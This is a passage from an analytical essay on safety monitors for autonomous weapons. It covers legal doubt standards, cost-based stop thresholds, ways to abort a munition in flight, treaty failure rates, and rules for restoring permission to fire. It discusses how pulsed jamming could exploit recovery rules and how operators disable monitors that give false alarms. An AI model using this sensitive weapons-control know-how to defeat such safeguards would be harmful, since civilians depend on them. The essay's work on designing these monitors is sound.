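States disagree partly because doubt is common in combat. Many reject the commentary's "slight doubt" standard as unrealistic, since intelligence is seldom complete. They also disagree about how much weight to give their own soldiers' safety. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that the rule on people whose status is in doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation (ICRC, *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*).

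In July 2023, the United States revised its law-of-war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The 2015 version had denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. According to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series on the West Point law blog Articles of War, the 2015 version argued that such a presumption would demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. The revised manual still permits attacks despite some doubt, if commanders act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

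In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Schmitt welcomes the change but accepts that the word "presumption" could make American forces too cautious. In a monitor, such caution would lead to false stops. In another instalment of the same series, a lawyer who has advised commanders objects that doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a commander told to presume civilian status must also be told how much certainty overcomes the presumption. This objection is harder to avoid with software, because a monitor cannot apply "substantial doubt" until someone replaces it with a number.

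Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty. Schmitt argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty for a more valuable target, after discounting its value for the chance that the attack fails or that success brings no benefit. The expected-cost rule gives a similar result, because a more valuable target raises C_false, which raises the threshold. Schmitt and Schauss express their approach in formulas but warn against using them for mechanical calculation.

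The presumption and the cost rule can conflict over the use of base rates. Suppose 998 of every 1,000 vehicles in an area are military, and dust hides the one that the munition is tracking. With a cost ratio of 50, the cost rule lets the dive continue, because the 0.2 per cent chance of a civilian vehicle is below the 2 per cent threshold. But the legal test concerns the particular vehicle. Sari cites the *Dragomir Milošević* case, in which the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and required military and civilian objects to be distinguished case by case. A monitor that follows this approach needs evidence about the vehicle itself, however few civilians drive through the area.

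### Models of search munitions

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology have modelled a closely related problem, in which a munition searches a wide area and may attack the wrong object. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques points out that such a munition differs from other searchers because every attack uses it up. Attacking a false target therefore also ends its chance of finding the real one.

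Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, looked for the sensor threshold that maximises the probability of attacking a real target while keeping the probability of attacking a false one below a cap. They made these assumptions:

- One munition with one warhead covers the whole search area at constant speed and height.
- Neither targets nor false targets move.
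- False targets lie scattered at random, with an average density known from intelligence.
- The sensor's error curve is known. If the sensor accepts a share h of real targets, it accepts a share f = h / (c − (c − 1)h) of false ones, where a higher c means a better sensor. The examples use c = 100.

In their first example, the munition searches for one real target among an average of 25 false ones. With no cap on the chance of attacking a false target, the best setting accepts 72.3 per cent of real targets and about 2.5 per cent of false ones. The munition then has a 53.5 per cent chance of attacking the real target and a 31.8 per cent chance of attacking a false one. Capping the chance of a false-target attack at 20 per cent lowers the chance of attacking the real target only slightly, to 48.3 per cent. With a cap of 10 per cent, the same formulas give about 32 per cent, so each further reduction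 in false-target attacks lowers the chance of attacking the real target by more than the last.

With a laxer setting than 72.3 per cent, the munition hits fewer real targets and more false ones, because it is more often used up on a false target before it reaches the real one. Even commanders who care only about destroying radars therefore have a reason to want some restraint.

In the model, a single threshold can also fail when the mix of real and false targets changes during the search. In another example, intelligence gives the target's approximate position, and the munition spirals outwards from there among evenly scattered false targets. The best fixed threshold gives a 61.5 per cent chance of attacking the real target, but a cap of 20 per cent on false-target attacks reduces this to 5.7 per cent. A threshold that can change during the flight does much better. In effect, it switches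 the sensor off once the munition is so far out that most of what it finds will be false targets. Where the mix of real and false targets stayed the same throughout the search, varying the threshold improved the result by at most 3.6 per cent.

Without a cap, the best varying threshold loosens as the flight goes on, because a munition that finishes its search without attacking achieves nothing in the model. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. It makes sense if wasted munitions are the only concern, but a low battery doesn't make a vehicle any more likely to be military. A tight cap largely removes the effect.

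Jacques, Bode and Pachter later optimised both the threshold and the area searched per unit of time in *Optimization of an Autonomous Weapon System's Operating Characteristic* (2009). The two settings interact because the quality of the error curve depends partly on how long the sensor can look at each object. A slower search can improve recognition, but the munition covers less ground.

These models describe the recogniser rather than the monitor, so a real target that the recogniser rejects is not a false stop. A false stop can also be a smaller loss than the wasted attack in the models, since a munition that breaks off early can go back to searching. The models treat all false targets alike, so attacking a decoy counts the same as attacking a school bus.

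### Mission-abort models

Reliability engineers study when a system should abandon a mission because it may be about to fail. Early models based the decision on the number of failed components, and some later ones on the number of shocks the system had suffered. According to *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025), models that used sensor signals did not account for false and missed alarms, so their policies performed worse than they could have.

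In the 2025 paper's model, the system deteriorates through hidden states, and the sensors give only imperfect signals of them. Aborting starts a rescue that takes time, and the mission counts as a complete failure. A policy is a set of rules for deciding from the sensor signals whether to continue or abort. Because the best policy can be highly unstructured, the paper approximates it with the best policy of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions about a system whose true state is hidden.

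The harm done by aborting the radar munition's attack changes from second to second, and the best threshold changes with it. If the munition breaks off at second 6, it returns to its circle and can try again, but at second 25 both the target and the munition may be lost. If a late false stop is five times as bad as an early one, and a missed stop is still 50 times as bad as an early false stop, the threshold under the expected-cost rule rises from 2 to 9 per cent.

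The simple cost rule treats every check as the last chance to decide, so it can stop the dive too soon when better evidence is on the way. At second 12, a breach probability of 5 per cent need not end the dive if the next few images will probably show whether there is a breach, because the munition can still turn away later. By second 26, there is almost no time left to turn away.

The comparison fails because a mission-abort model weighs the loss of the system against the loss of the mission, and the operator bears both. A missed stop could kill people on a bus, who gain nothing from saving the munition or completing the mission. Their deaths are no less serious when the munition has become harder to save. A cap on missed stops would keep the threshold from rising too far late in the engagement.

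### Civilian deaths and military advantage on one scale

The expected-cost rule requires someone to state how much worse it is to kill civilians than to stop a lawful attack, and many lawyers and philosophers object to that. The ICRC argues that a person's legal status depends on qualitative assessments made in context, which no one can reduce to numbers in a target profile.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects on moral grounds that balancing the costs of error ignores the difference between killing people and letting them die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. Suppose planners consider the escape of an enemy leader three times as bad as killing a civilian by mistake. Under the cost rule, the weapon would stop only if its target was more than 75 per cent likely to be a civilian, so it would attack a person who was 70 per cent likely to be one.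 Haque considers such results sufficient reason to reject the balancing approach.

He proposes a minimum level of certainty that no military advantage can lower. A soldier must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. As Schmitt and Schauss explain his test, the evidence must clearly favour that conclusion and be solid enough to support a belief at all. Above the minimum, the required certainty depends on how much harm an error would do, with extra weight given to killing. A targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat nearly always requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

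*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, accepts a minimum but would define it as the preponderance of the evidence, because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. It also argues that giving killing extra weight above the minimum counts the same consideration twice, and that any extra weight should in any case be small, because combatants have special duties to protect one another.

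Both positions allow some weighing of costs but limit it. A monitor can satisfy both by using the lower of the cost rule's threshold and a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling of 50 per cent, the attack on the supposed leader would stop. The radar munition would behave as before, since its 2 per cent threshold is already lower.

With that ceiling in place, a common scale is defensible. Every threshold implies a ratio once the base rate is known, even if the designers don't state it. The rule of proportionality already requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, although "excessive" does not specify a ratio. Military advantage also includes saving lives, since a radar that survives may guide a missile at an aircrew the next day. The ICRC's objection still rules out using the ratio to prove that a particular attack is lawful. The objection is weaker against using it to decide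 how readily a machine should break off an attack, because the designers have to choose some threshold anyway.

### Who should fix the ratio

If nobody else chooses the ratio, the engineers choose it by default when they tune the software. In Kish and colleagues' model, the designer or mission planner sets the cap on false-target attacks. Sari describes two configurations, based on existing munitions, in which people set the required level of certainty before launch. He warns that a weapon that adjusted that level itself would start to blur the line between applying a legal classification and making one.

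Engineers are the right people to measure the error curve, but they have no special authority to decide how many lost attacks a civilian life is worth. Commanders know more about the target's value and the likely presence of civilians. However, they suffer directly from false stops, while civilians on the other side suffer from missed ones, so commanders under pressure have a reason to accept few lost attacks for each civilian life saved.

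It would be better for governments to set a minimum ratio and a ceiling on doubt for each class of weapon, and to let commanders make the monitor stricter for a particular mission. Governments already impose such standards as policy. Schmitt and Schauss note that in 2013 American rules for counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields required "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt. Commanders would still have to supply the base rate, and a unit that moved from open country to the edge of a town would have to update it before the next launch.

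Sari discusses programming a weapon to disengage as soon as it identifies any concern about collateral harm. This strict threshold avoids the need for a machine to judge proportionality, but it severely limits the weapon's usefulness. He adds that avoiding all risk to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding risk to civilians. Near a village, almost every attack could damage a shed or a fence.

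### Ship defence and attacks near civilians

A ship's defensive gun and a munition that attacks radars near civilians need different thresholds. A false stop by the munition leaves a radar intact, though another munition may be able to attack it later, while a false stop by the gun may let the missile it was shooting at hit the ship.

Suppose a false stop by the ship's gun would kill an average of 50 sailors, while firing on a passenger aircraft by mistake would kill 150 people. A missed stop would then kill three times as many people as a false stop, which puts the threshold at 25 per cent. If the ship used the munition's 2 per cent threshold instead, it would hold its fire against an object that was 97 per cent certain to be a missile. Holding fire would cause an expected 48.5 deaths, compared with 4.5 from firing. If the munition used the ship's threshold, it would continue its dive even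 with a 20 per cent chance that people were in the blast area.

Haque's distinction matters here because the enemy kills the sailors, while the ship kills the passengers. If each passenger's death therefore counted double, the ratio would rise to 6 and the threshold would fall to 14 per cent. *Deontological Distinction in War* would give this difference little or no weight, since the gun's users owe their shipmates protection. In both cases, the ship's threshold remains well above the munition's.

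Legal proposals also vary the standard with the situation. Geoffrey Corn, whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarise, borrows a scale from American rules on police searches. He would accept reasonable suspicion for military personnel and equipment, particularly in conventional war. He would require probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. He proposes something close to clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets outside areas of active hostilities.

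A single weapon should also have different thresholds for different objects. If wrongly killing one person is 50 times as bad as a false stop, and a bus carries 40 people, then wrongly hitting the bus is 2,000 times as bad as a false stop, and the weapon should stop if the probability that a bus is present exceeds about 0.05 per cent. On almost any road, the probability is higher than that before any camera evidence is considered. The munition should therefore continue only if it has a clear view of the whole blast area and can rule out a bus. Wrongly hitting a shed might be no worse than a false stop, so the dive could continue even if the camera probably showed a shed.

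## Stopping the weapon and restoring its permission to fire

Once the evidence of a breach crosses the threshold, the weapon must deal with the explosive it is carrying. A factory robot can cut the power to its motors and stand still, and a self-driving car can brake and wait at the roadside. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) says that standards for such machines require a way to intervene and deactivate them, or a fail-safe. But a munition that cuts its power in mid-dive keeps falling along much the same path.

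### Why a weapon in flight has no obvious safe state

The least harmful course depends on the munition's remaining height and power, the state of its fuze, and what lies below. A munition over a town with a nearly flat battery will come down within minutes, and any street may have people in it. If it explodes in the air, fragments fall on whoever is underneath, but if it crashes with the warhead disarmed, the explosive stays on the ground, where a child or an enemy engineer could find it.

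A disarmed munition is still a heavy object moving fast. A 20-kilogram munition (an invented weight) moving at 75 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 20 × 75², or about 56,000 joules, as much as a one-tonne car at 38 kilometres an hour.

Designers therefore need a ranked list of safe states, and the munition has to work out at every check which of them it can still reach. For the radar munition, the list might be:

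1. Return to the circle with the warhead safe, if height and power allow.
2. Steer for a patch of ground that planners examined before launch, and disarm on the way.
3. Disarm and hit whatever lies ahead.

A munition that disarmed and flew on would strike the radar without exploding, which could save the people in a bus parked beside it. Disarming would do much less to protect someone standing directly in the munition's path.

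### Seven stopping actions compared

The terms for the last three actions below come from landmine law. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, defines self-destruction as an automatic mechanism that destroys the munition. Self-neutralisation makes the munition inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation does the same by irreversibly exhausting an essential component, such as a battery.

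The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except for the Gator mine.

| Action | Speed | Danger that remains | Can the weapon resume? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding fire | Immediate, but useless for rounds already fired | The target, if it is a threat | Yes, at once | Ships' close-in guns |
| Breaking lock | A fraction of a second | An armed weapon, still on its old course until it steers | Yes, with a new lock | Mini Harpy |
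| Diverting | One to several seconds | A crash elsewhere if it cannot climb | Yes, given height and power | Harop |
| Returning | Minutes | A live warhead flying over friendly troops | Yes, after recovery | Some loitering munitions with fuel to spare |
| Self-destruction | Milliseconds after the trigger | Blast and fragments at that spot | No | Warheads of the CBU-105 bomb |
| Self-neutralisation | A fraction of a second | Intact explosive | Usually not | The same warheads after landing |
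| Self-deactivation | 90 to 120 days in the Gator mine | Full danger until the battery dies, then intact explosive | No | Gator mine |

Public descriptions of aborted dives mostly concern munitions from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). They describe operators calling off the attack, though a monitor could trigger the same manoeuvres. A brochure from IAI (2025) lists an "attack and abort capability" for the Harop. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) says that if the target no longer meets the conditions for attack, the operator can abort before impact and use the same Harop against another target within its nine-hour flight. The smaller Mini Harpy locks on to a radar's emissions, and Janes, a defence publisher, quotes IAI as promising "cessation of attack at any stage".

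The CBU-105, an American cluster bomb, has an automatic stop. It releases 40 small warheads called skeets, which look for vehicles with infrared and laser sensors. According to the manufacturer's account, reported by The World (2015), a skeet that finds no target deactivates within eight seconds of launch, explodes harmlessly 50 feet above the ground or switches itself off after landing. Only the absence of a target triggers the stop, so a skeet that has found a lorry does not check whether a bus is next to it.

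### The point of no return for a small drone

IAI's phrase "at any stage" cannot be literally true of steering away. Suppose a drone flies at 40 metres per second and has to move its point of impact 20 metres sideways, and that it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared. For a shift s and an acceleration a, the time it needs is

t = √(2s / a) = √(2 × 20 / 20) ≈ 1.4 seconds.

In that time the drone covers 57 metres. If the monitor needs half a second to detect the hazard, the drone covers another 20 metres first. With speed v and detection delay d, the total is

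v × (d + √(2s / a)) = 40 × (0.5 + 1.41) ≈ 77 metres.

A person who steps into view when the drone is 70 metres away appears too late. The formula assumes constant sideways acceleration, but a drone flying a true arc needs almost the same time. Its turning radius is v²/a, or 80 metres, and it reaches a 20-metre offset after 1.45 seconds.

| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 77 m |
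| Detection takes 1 second | 97 m |
| Position error adds 15 m to the shift | 95 m |
| The shift is 80 m | 133 m |
| The drone flies at 75 m/s | 144 m |
| The drone can accelerate at 40 m/s² | 60 m |

Speeding up detection is often cheaper than making the drone turn harder. Cutting the delay by a quarter of a second saves 10 metres. To save as much by turning harder, the drone would have to accelerate at about 30 metres per second squared instead of 20, which requires stronger wings or motors. These figures also leave out the time the drone needs to roll into its turn.

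A munition can be disarmed later than it can be steered away. If the drone's fuze can make itself safe in 0.05 seconds, the drone travels 22 metres before the warhead is harmless, including the half-second detection delay. Between 77 and 22 metres from the target, the drone can no longer miss it by 20 metres but can still be disarmed in time. The radar munition can likewise still be disarmed for a time after second 27, its last moment for steering clear. Some fuzes cannot return to a safe condition once armed, so munitions with those fuzes have only the steering deadline.

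### Reliability figures in treaties

Calculations like these assume that the stopping action works. Public evidence on whether it does comes mainly from mines and cluster bombs, whose safety devices act after the weapon has missed its target or is no longer needed.

The oldest treaty demands perfection. Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids three things:

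- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them
- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII gives no permitted failure rate. States whose mines could not yet meet the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible", and the convention applied only if every party to the war had joined it. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it influenced customary law.

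Amended Protocol II set numerical limits on how often mines may fail to disable themselves, rather than requiring perfect reliability. It entered into force in December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties. The limits, set out in its Technical Annex, apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, and to others used outside marked areas. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works after 120 days. If 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in at most 1 per cent of those.

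The rule applies to how states design and build the mines and doesn't require anyone to measure the results in the field. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires only an "effective" mechanism with a back-up, "to the extent feasible", and gives no figure.

### Failure rates in the field

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense put the self-destruct failure rate at 0.01 per cent, which implies about 12 duds. In 2002 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that a clearance contractor had reported 1,977 duds in one of the seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield. Even if every mine had landed in that sector, the failure rate would have been 1.7 per cent.

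The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable. The contractor had counted 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432 of them. This is a serious discrepancy, but even without those 746, the contractor counted 1,231 duds, about 100 times as many as the official rate implies. For the official rate to be correct, most of those would also have to be misidentified.

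The department's own documents support this. An Army field manual says 2 to 5 per cent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct, while proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines left no live ones behind. A failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent would satisfy the Protocol's 10 per cent limit. It is harder to establish whether the mines would have met the 120-day limit, because a dud with a dead battery no longer works as a mine. Some of the contractor's staff believed that Gator mines exploded without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, possibly because of the heat.

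Cluster bomblets show a similar gap between tests and combat. The Israeli M85, which has a self-destruct mechanism, had a claimed failure rate below 1 per cent. King, Dullum and Østern (*M85*, 2007) surveyed sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and calculated failure rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent at the three with the best data. In many duds, the fuze had been damaged as the bomblet left its shell, which disabled both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism. Tests had missed much of the problem because they took place on hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed.

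Norwegian People's Aid re-released the study in September 2025 and rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*, the CBU-105 was the only standard US Air Force cluster munition to meet the Pentagon's requirement of a failure rate below 1 per cent. In Yemen, Human Rights Watch (2016) found evidence of at least three attacks that left canisters with their skeets still attached, even though each skeet had its own self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Three attacks are too few to calculate a failure rate.

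These percentages do not apply to a munition in flight, which is a different machine, but the causes of failure may well be similar. A blow that damages a munition's guidance can also damage the fuze that should disarm it, and a test over a clear range does not reproduce the conditions in which a stop is needed.

An unreliable stopping action also reduces the number of unlawful strikes the monitor can prevent. The monitor in the earlier example caught 19 of 20 unlawful engagements. If the stopping action works only 90 per cent of the time, it prevents about 17 of those 19, and the number of unlawful strikes rises from one to about three.

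### When to give permission back

A munition that has broken off and returned to its circle may later be fit to attack again. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, argued against restoring permission as soon as the failed condition holds again. His example is a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation, correctly gives up its permission to attack, and then receives one clean position update. If permission returned as soon as the condition held, that single reading would be enough to restore it in full.

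The result can be rapid switching between states, which power engineers call flapping. *Decentralized Approach to Detect and Eliminate Flapping Phenomena due to Flexible Resources* (2025) defines flapping as sustained oscillation caused by uncoordinated or counter-productive switching. In Oktenli's "permission flapping", the weapon repeatedly loses and regains its permission to attack because the evidence keeps crossing a threshold. An enemy can cause this deliberately with pulses of jamming.

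The usual way to prevent rapid switching is hysteresis, in which the system uses one threshold for switching off and a stricter one for switching back on. A heating thermostat that starts at 19 degrees and stops at 21 uses it to avoid turning on and off all day. Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even if each of its states is stable, a result from control theory that *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) explains for computer systems. When all the states share a common margin of stability, staying long enough in each state on average is enough to prevent this.

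Oktenli would have a weapon contract its permissions immediately but recover them deliberately. His proposal has four parts:

1. Before the weapon enters service, its designers list the evidence that each kind of action requires. Navigating needs less than tracking a target, and tracking needs less than attacking one.
2. A mandatory condition that fails removes the permission at once. The permission returns only after good evidence has persisted, or after independent confirmation, fresh operator input or some combination of these.
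3. The restored permission is valid only for the evidence that earned it. If the sensor image, target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the attack, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, for example with pulsed jamming, and record which permissions the weapon holds at each moment.

He does not propose a single waiting time for all weapons, because a defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

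### One engagement under two recovery rules

Suppose the radar munition may attack only if its estimated position error is below 15 metres. Under the simple rule, permission returns whenever the error falls below 15 metres again, and the munition keeps its original identification of the vehicle. Under the deliberate rule, the error must stay below 10 metres for ten seconds, and the munition must then identify the vehicle again. The figures are invented.

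| Second | Event | Simple rule | Deliberate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The munition selects the radar; error 6 m | May attack | May attack |
| 8 | Jamming raises the error to 22 m | Breaks off | Breaks off |
| 11 | Error falls to 13 m | Turns to attack again | Keeps circling, since 13 m is above 10 m |
| 13 | A new pulse raises it to 20 m | Breaks off again | Keeps circling |
| 16 | Error falls to 7 m and stays there | Turns to attack again | Starts counting |
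| 20 | The radar drives behind a barn; a television van comes out and the track jumps to it | Begins its dive on the van | Drops the old identification |
| 26 | Ten clean seconds have passed | Still diving on the van | Examines the van, finds a poor match and resumes its search |

Hysteresis prevents the second attack run at second 11, but it would not have saved the van, because the position data really were good by second 26. The munition spares the van because its new permission requires a new identification, so a longer wait would not remove the need to tie permission to the evidence for it.

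Some stops should latch, meaning that they stay in force until someone resets them, even if the condition that caused them has gone. Bad navigation and a blocked camera view are reasonable candidates for automatic recovery, but a stop for surrender should latch because crew members who have surrendered do not lose their protection when they lower their hands. A stop caused by a failed monitor should also latch, since the munition would otherwise rely on the faulty monitor to report that it was working again.

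The latch can cover one vehicle, an area or the whole weapon. After a surrender, latching only the radar vehicle lets the munition look for another target, provided it can recognise that vehicle later. If it can't, and it has no link for an operator to reset it, it is safer to latch the whole weapon and end the mission.

### Jamming and the evidence for deliberate recovery

An enemy can exploit the waiting period before permission to fire returns. If the period is ten seconds, a jammer that transmits for one second in every ten never leaves a long enough gap for permission to return. This protects the radar as well as continuous jamming would, and Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate.

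He answers the threat of a jammed sanctuary with a "degraded-mode floor", under which the weapon loses only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It may still navigate, track the target, relay data or move elsewhere, and it could still attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree. This preserves the munition, but if no such exception applies, the radar survives for as long as the jammer works. If the rule instead required 20 clean seconds out of the last 30, one-second pulses would no longer block recovery, but the munition would be attacking soon after someone had tampered with its evidence.

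The deliberate rule is still the better choice for a munition near civilians, because the enemy can only use it to stop the weapon from attacking, while the simple rule lets the enemy influence when the weapon attacks. A ship's gun facing a missile cannot wait ten seconds, so it needs a shorter delay or an operator.

There is little measured evidence for methods of stopping a weapon and restoring its permission to fire. Oktenli's technical report, *HMAA* (2026), calculates a weapon's authority as a number between 0 and 1 from the operator's quality, confidence in the context, the threat in the environment and trust in the sensors. It multiplies these factors, so a complete loss of sensor trust reduces authority to zero whatever the other values are. The report tests this only in software.

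*Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reports results from 350 simulated runs. His method led to unsafe actions 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for a single on–off threshold and 18.7 per cent for a Simplex switch. He proposes 75 runs with a small wheeled robot to find out how much of that advantage remains with real sensor noise. In those runs, an unsafe action is a command that exceeds the robot's current speed or turning limit, so even a good result would not show how well the method prevents wrongful strikes.

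### What an operator needs to confirm or override a stop

A person can decide whether the attack resumes, which is one of the two options the American directive allows. Like an abort command, this decision requires a working link, enough time and what the ICRC calls situational awareness.

There is too little time for most confirmations during a dive. Suppose the monitor detects a bus at second 14. The link takes half a second, the operator needs three seconds to notice the alert and six to examine the image, and the reply takes one more. The answer arrives at second 24.5, which is 2.5 seconds before the point of no return. If the operator took three seconds longer, a munition that kept diving while it waited would hit the radar with the bus beside it. If the monitor first detected the bus at second 24, even a reply without that delay would arrive after the point of no return.

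The munition should therefore turn away before it requests authorisation. It can then circle for minutes while it waits for a reply. This fits a principle that Oktenli set out in June 2026, also for the Modern War Institute, that a system should pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive. He would also enforce the authorisation requirement outside the AI system, preferably in hardware, so that an enemy who deceives the AI cannot bypass the check.

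Overriding a correct stop has the same effect as missing it, so it makes sense to let operators abort for any reason but override only when they have information the weapon lacks, such as that the red cross on a roof is fake. The display would have to show which condition failed, the image that caused the stop and the age of that image. An operator who sees only "attack suspended: resume?" can do little more than repeat the original order.

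Even a well-informed operator is an imperfect safeguard. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and of a "moral buffer", where operators feel less responsible because a machine stands between them and the result. Both make it likely that an operator will accept a weapon's "all clear" without checking it closely.

### False alarms and disabled monitors

Operators learn to disregard stops when many of them are false. In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had people work on a task while responding to alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. Most of the others responded to all of the alarms or none.

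Weapon operators might behave differently from laboratory volunteers, but the pattern would be damaging if it held. In the earlier example of 1,000 engagements, the monitor made 68 stops, of which 19 (28 per cent) were correct. An operator with no better evidence who upheld 28 per cent of all stops would uphold about five of the correct ones. The other 14 unlawful attacks would resume, and the monitor had already missed one.

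A less sensitive monitor could then protect more people. With the threshold raised from 1.645 to 2.33, the same monitor catches about 17 of the 20 unlawful engagements and makes ten false stops, so about 63 per cent of its stops are correct. If the operator upholds that share of stops, ten or eleven unlawful attacks stay stopped, twice as many as before. This assumption is close to a worst case, because a real operator would have an image to look at. But designers still need to measure how operators respond before choosing the threshold for a supervised weapon.

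People also switch off alarms that annoy them. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The airport's radar had a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low, but the US aviation authority had blocked its warnings across most of the area because too many were false. American investigators found that this decision contributed to the crash and that a working system would have alerted the controller about a minute beforehand.

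A unit that keeps losing attacks to false stops will face the same temptation. If the software allows it, someone can widen the limits or disable a condition before launch, and a munition without a link then flies with no monitor and no operator. Designers can have the software record such changes and require a second person to approve them, but a commander who has seen three radars escape because of false stops will probably give that approval.

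## The operational cost of interrupting engagements

The commander who disables a monitor after losing three radars has good reason to complain, because a false stop can do far more harm than wasting a dive. The harm depends mostly on what the weapon was attacking. Militaries do not seem to publish records of losses from false stops, so most of the calculations below are illustrative.

### Five costs of a false stop

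- The target escapes. A vehicle-mounted radar may drive off, and finding it again can take days.
- An attacker gets through. If a defensive weapon holds its fire against a real missile, the missile may hit the ship.
- The munition is gone. A loitering munition that breaks off late in its dive may be too low to climb away.
- Someone has to attack again. A second attack exposes the launch crew to return fire, and people near the target to another explosion.
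- Troops lose confidence in the weapon. They may leave it unused, switch to a cruder one or disable the monitor.

Repeating an attack adds little danger to civilians if the unit uses the same munition. In the earlier example of 1,000 engagements, the monitor made 49 false stops. If the unit repeated all 49 attacks and 2 per cent of them became unlawful, the monitor would need to stop about one more attack, with a 5 per cent chance of missing it. The danger is much greater if the commander gives up on the munition and shells the area instead.

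| | Ship defence | Attack on a fleeing vehicle | Attack on a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss | The missile may hit the ship | The vehicle may disappear | Delay |
| Time left to try again | Seconds | Minutes, if the munition can still see the vehicle | Days |
| Loss of the munition | Minor compared with the ship | Serious if no other munition is in reach | Often the largest direct cost |
| Second attack | Often impossible | A new search in new surroundings | Crew exposed again, defenders warned |

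For the two attacks, a rough formula adds up the first, third and fourth costs:

C = eV + mM + (1 − e)R

Here e is the chance that the target escapes, V is the target's value, m is the chance of losing the munition, M is the munition's price, and R is the cost of a second attack, including its risks. Suppose the munition costs one unit, either target is worth 20, a second attack costs two, and a late stop destroys the munition half the time. A bridge cannot escape, so a false stop costs 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 units. If the vehicle has a 60 per cent chance of escaping, a false stop costs (0.6 × 20) + 0.5 + (0.4 × 2) = 13.3 units, more than five times as much.

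In ship defence, the length of the stop matters most. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes into view 15 kilometres away, 50 seconds before impact. If firing an interceptor and checking the result takes 20 seconds, the ship can fire twice with ten seconds to spare. It can still fire twice after a false stop of up to ten seconds, but a 15-second stop leaves time for only one shot. If each interceptor is 80 per cent effective, losing the second shot raises the chance that the missile gets through from 4 to 20 per cent.

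Even a justified interruption can be disastrous. During the Falklands War in 1982, the frigate HMS Broadsword was about to engage Argentine jets with Seawolf missiles when HMS Coventry, the destroyer they were attacking, manoeuvred across the line of sight (Royal Navy, 2021). The jets' bombs sank Coventry. The interruption was justified because firing through a friendly ship would have been dangerous, but a false stop at that moment would have done as much harm.

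### Eight missiles and sixteen interceptors

Suppose eight missiles approach a ship, which assigns two interceptors to each, and every interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. The probability that both interceptors fail and a missile gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The expected number of missiles that get through, known as leakers, is 8 × 0.04 = 0.32.

If a monitor with a 5 per cent false-stop rate makes a separate decision about each interceptor, and its errors are independent, each interceptor succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Both fail with probability 0.24², or 0.058. If a single false stop cancels both shots, the missile gets through whenever the stop occurs and in 4 per cent of the remaining cases, so its probability of getting through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088.

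| | Chance that a particular missile gets through | Expected leakers | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false stops | 4% | 0.32 | 72% |
| Each shot stopped independently | 5.8% | 0.46 | 62% |
| One stop cancels both shots | 8.8% | 0.70 | 48% |

The same 5 per cent rate therefore adds 0.14 leakers in the design with independent stops and 0.38 in the other. Adding interceptors does little to improve the second design. It still has 0.46 expected leakers with three interceptors per missile, no better than the first design with two. The figure cannot fall below 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, however many interceptors are used.

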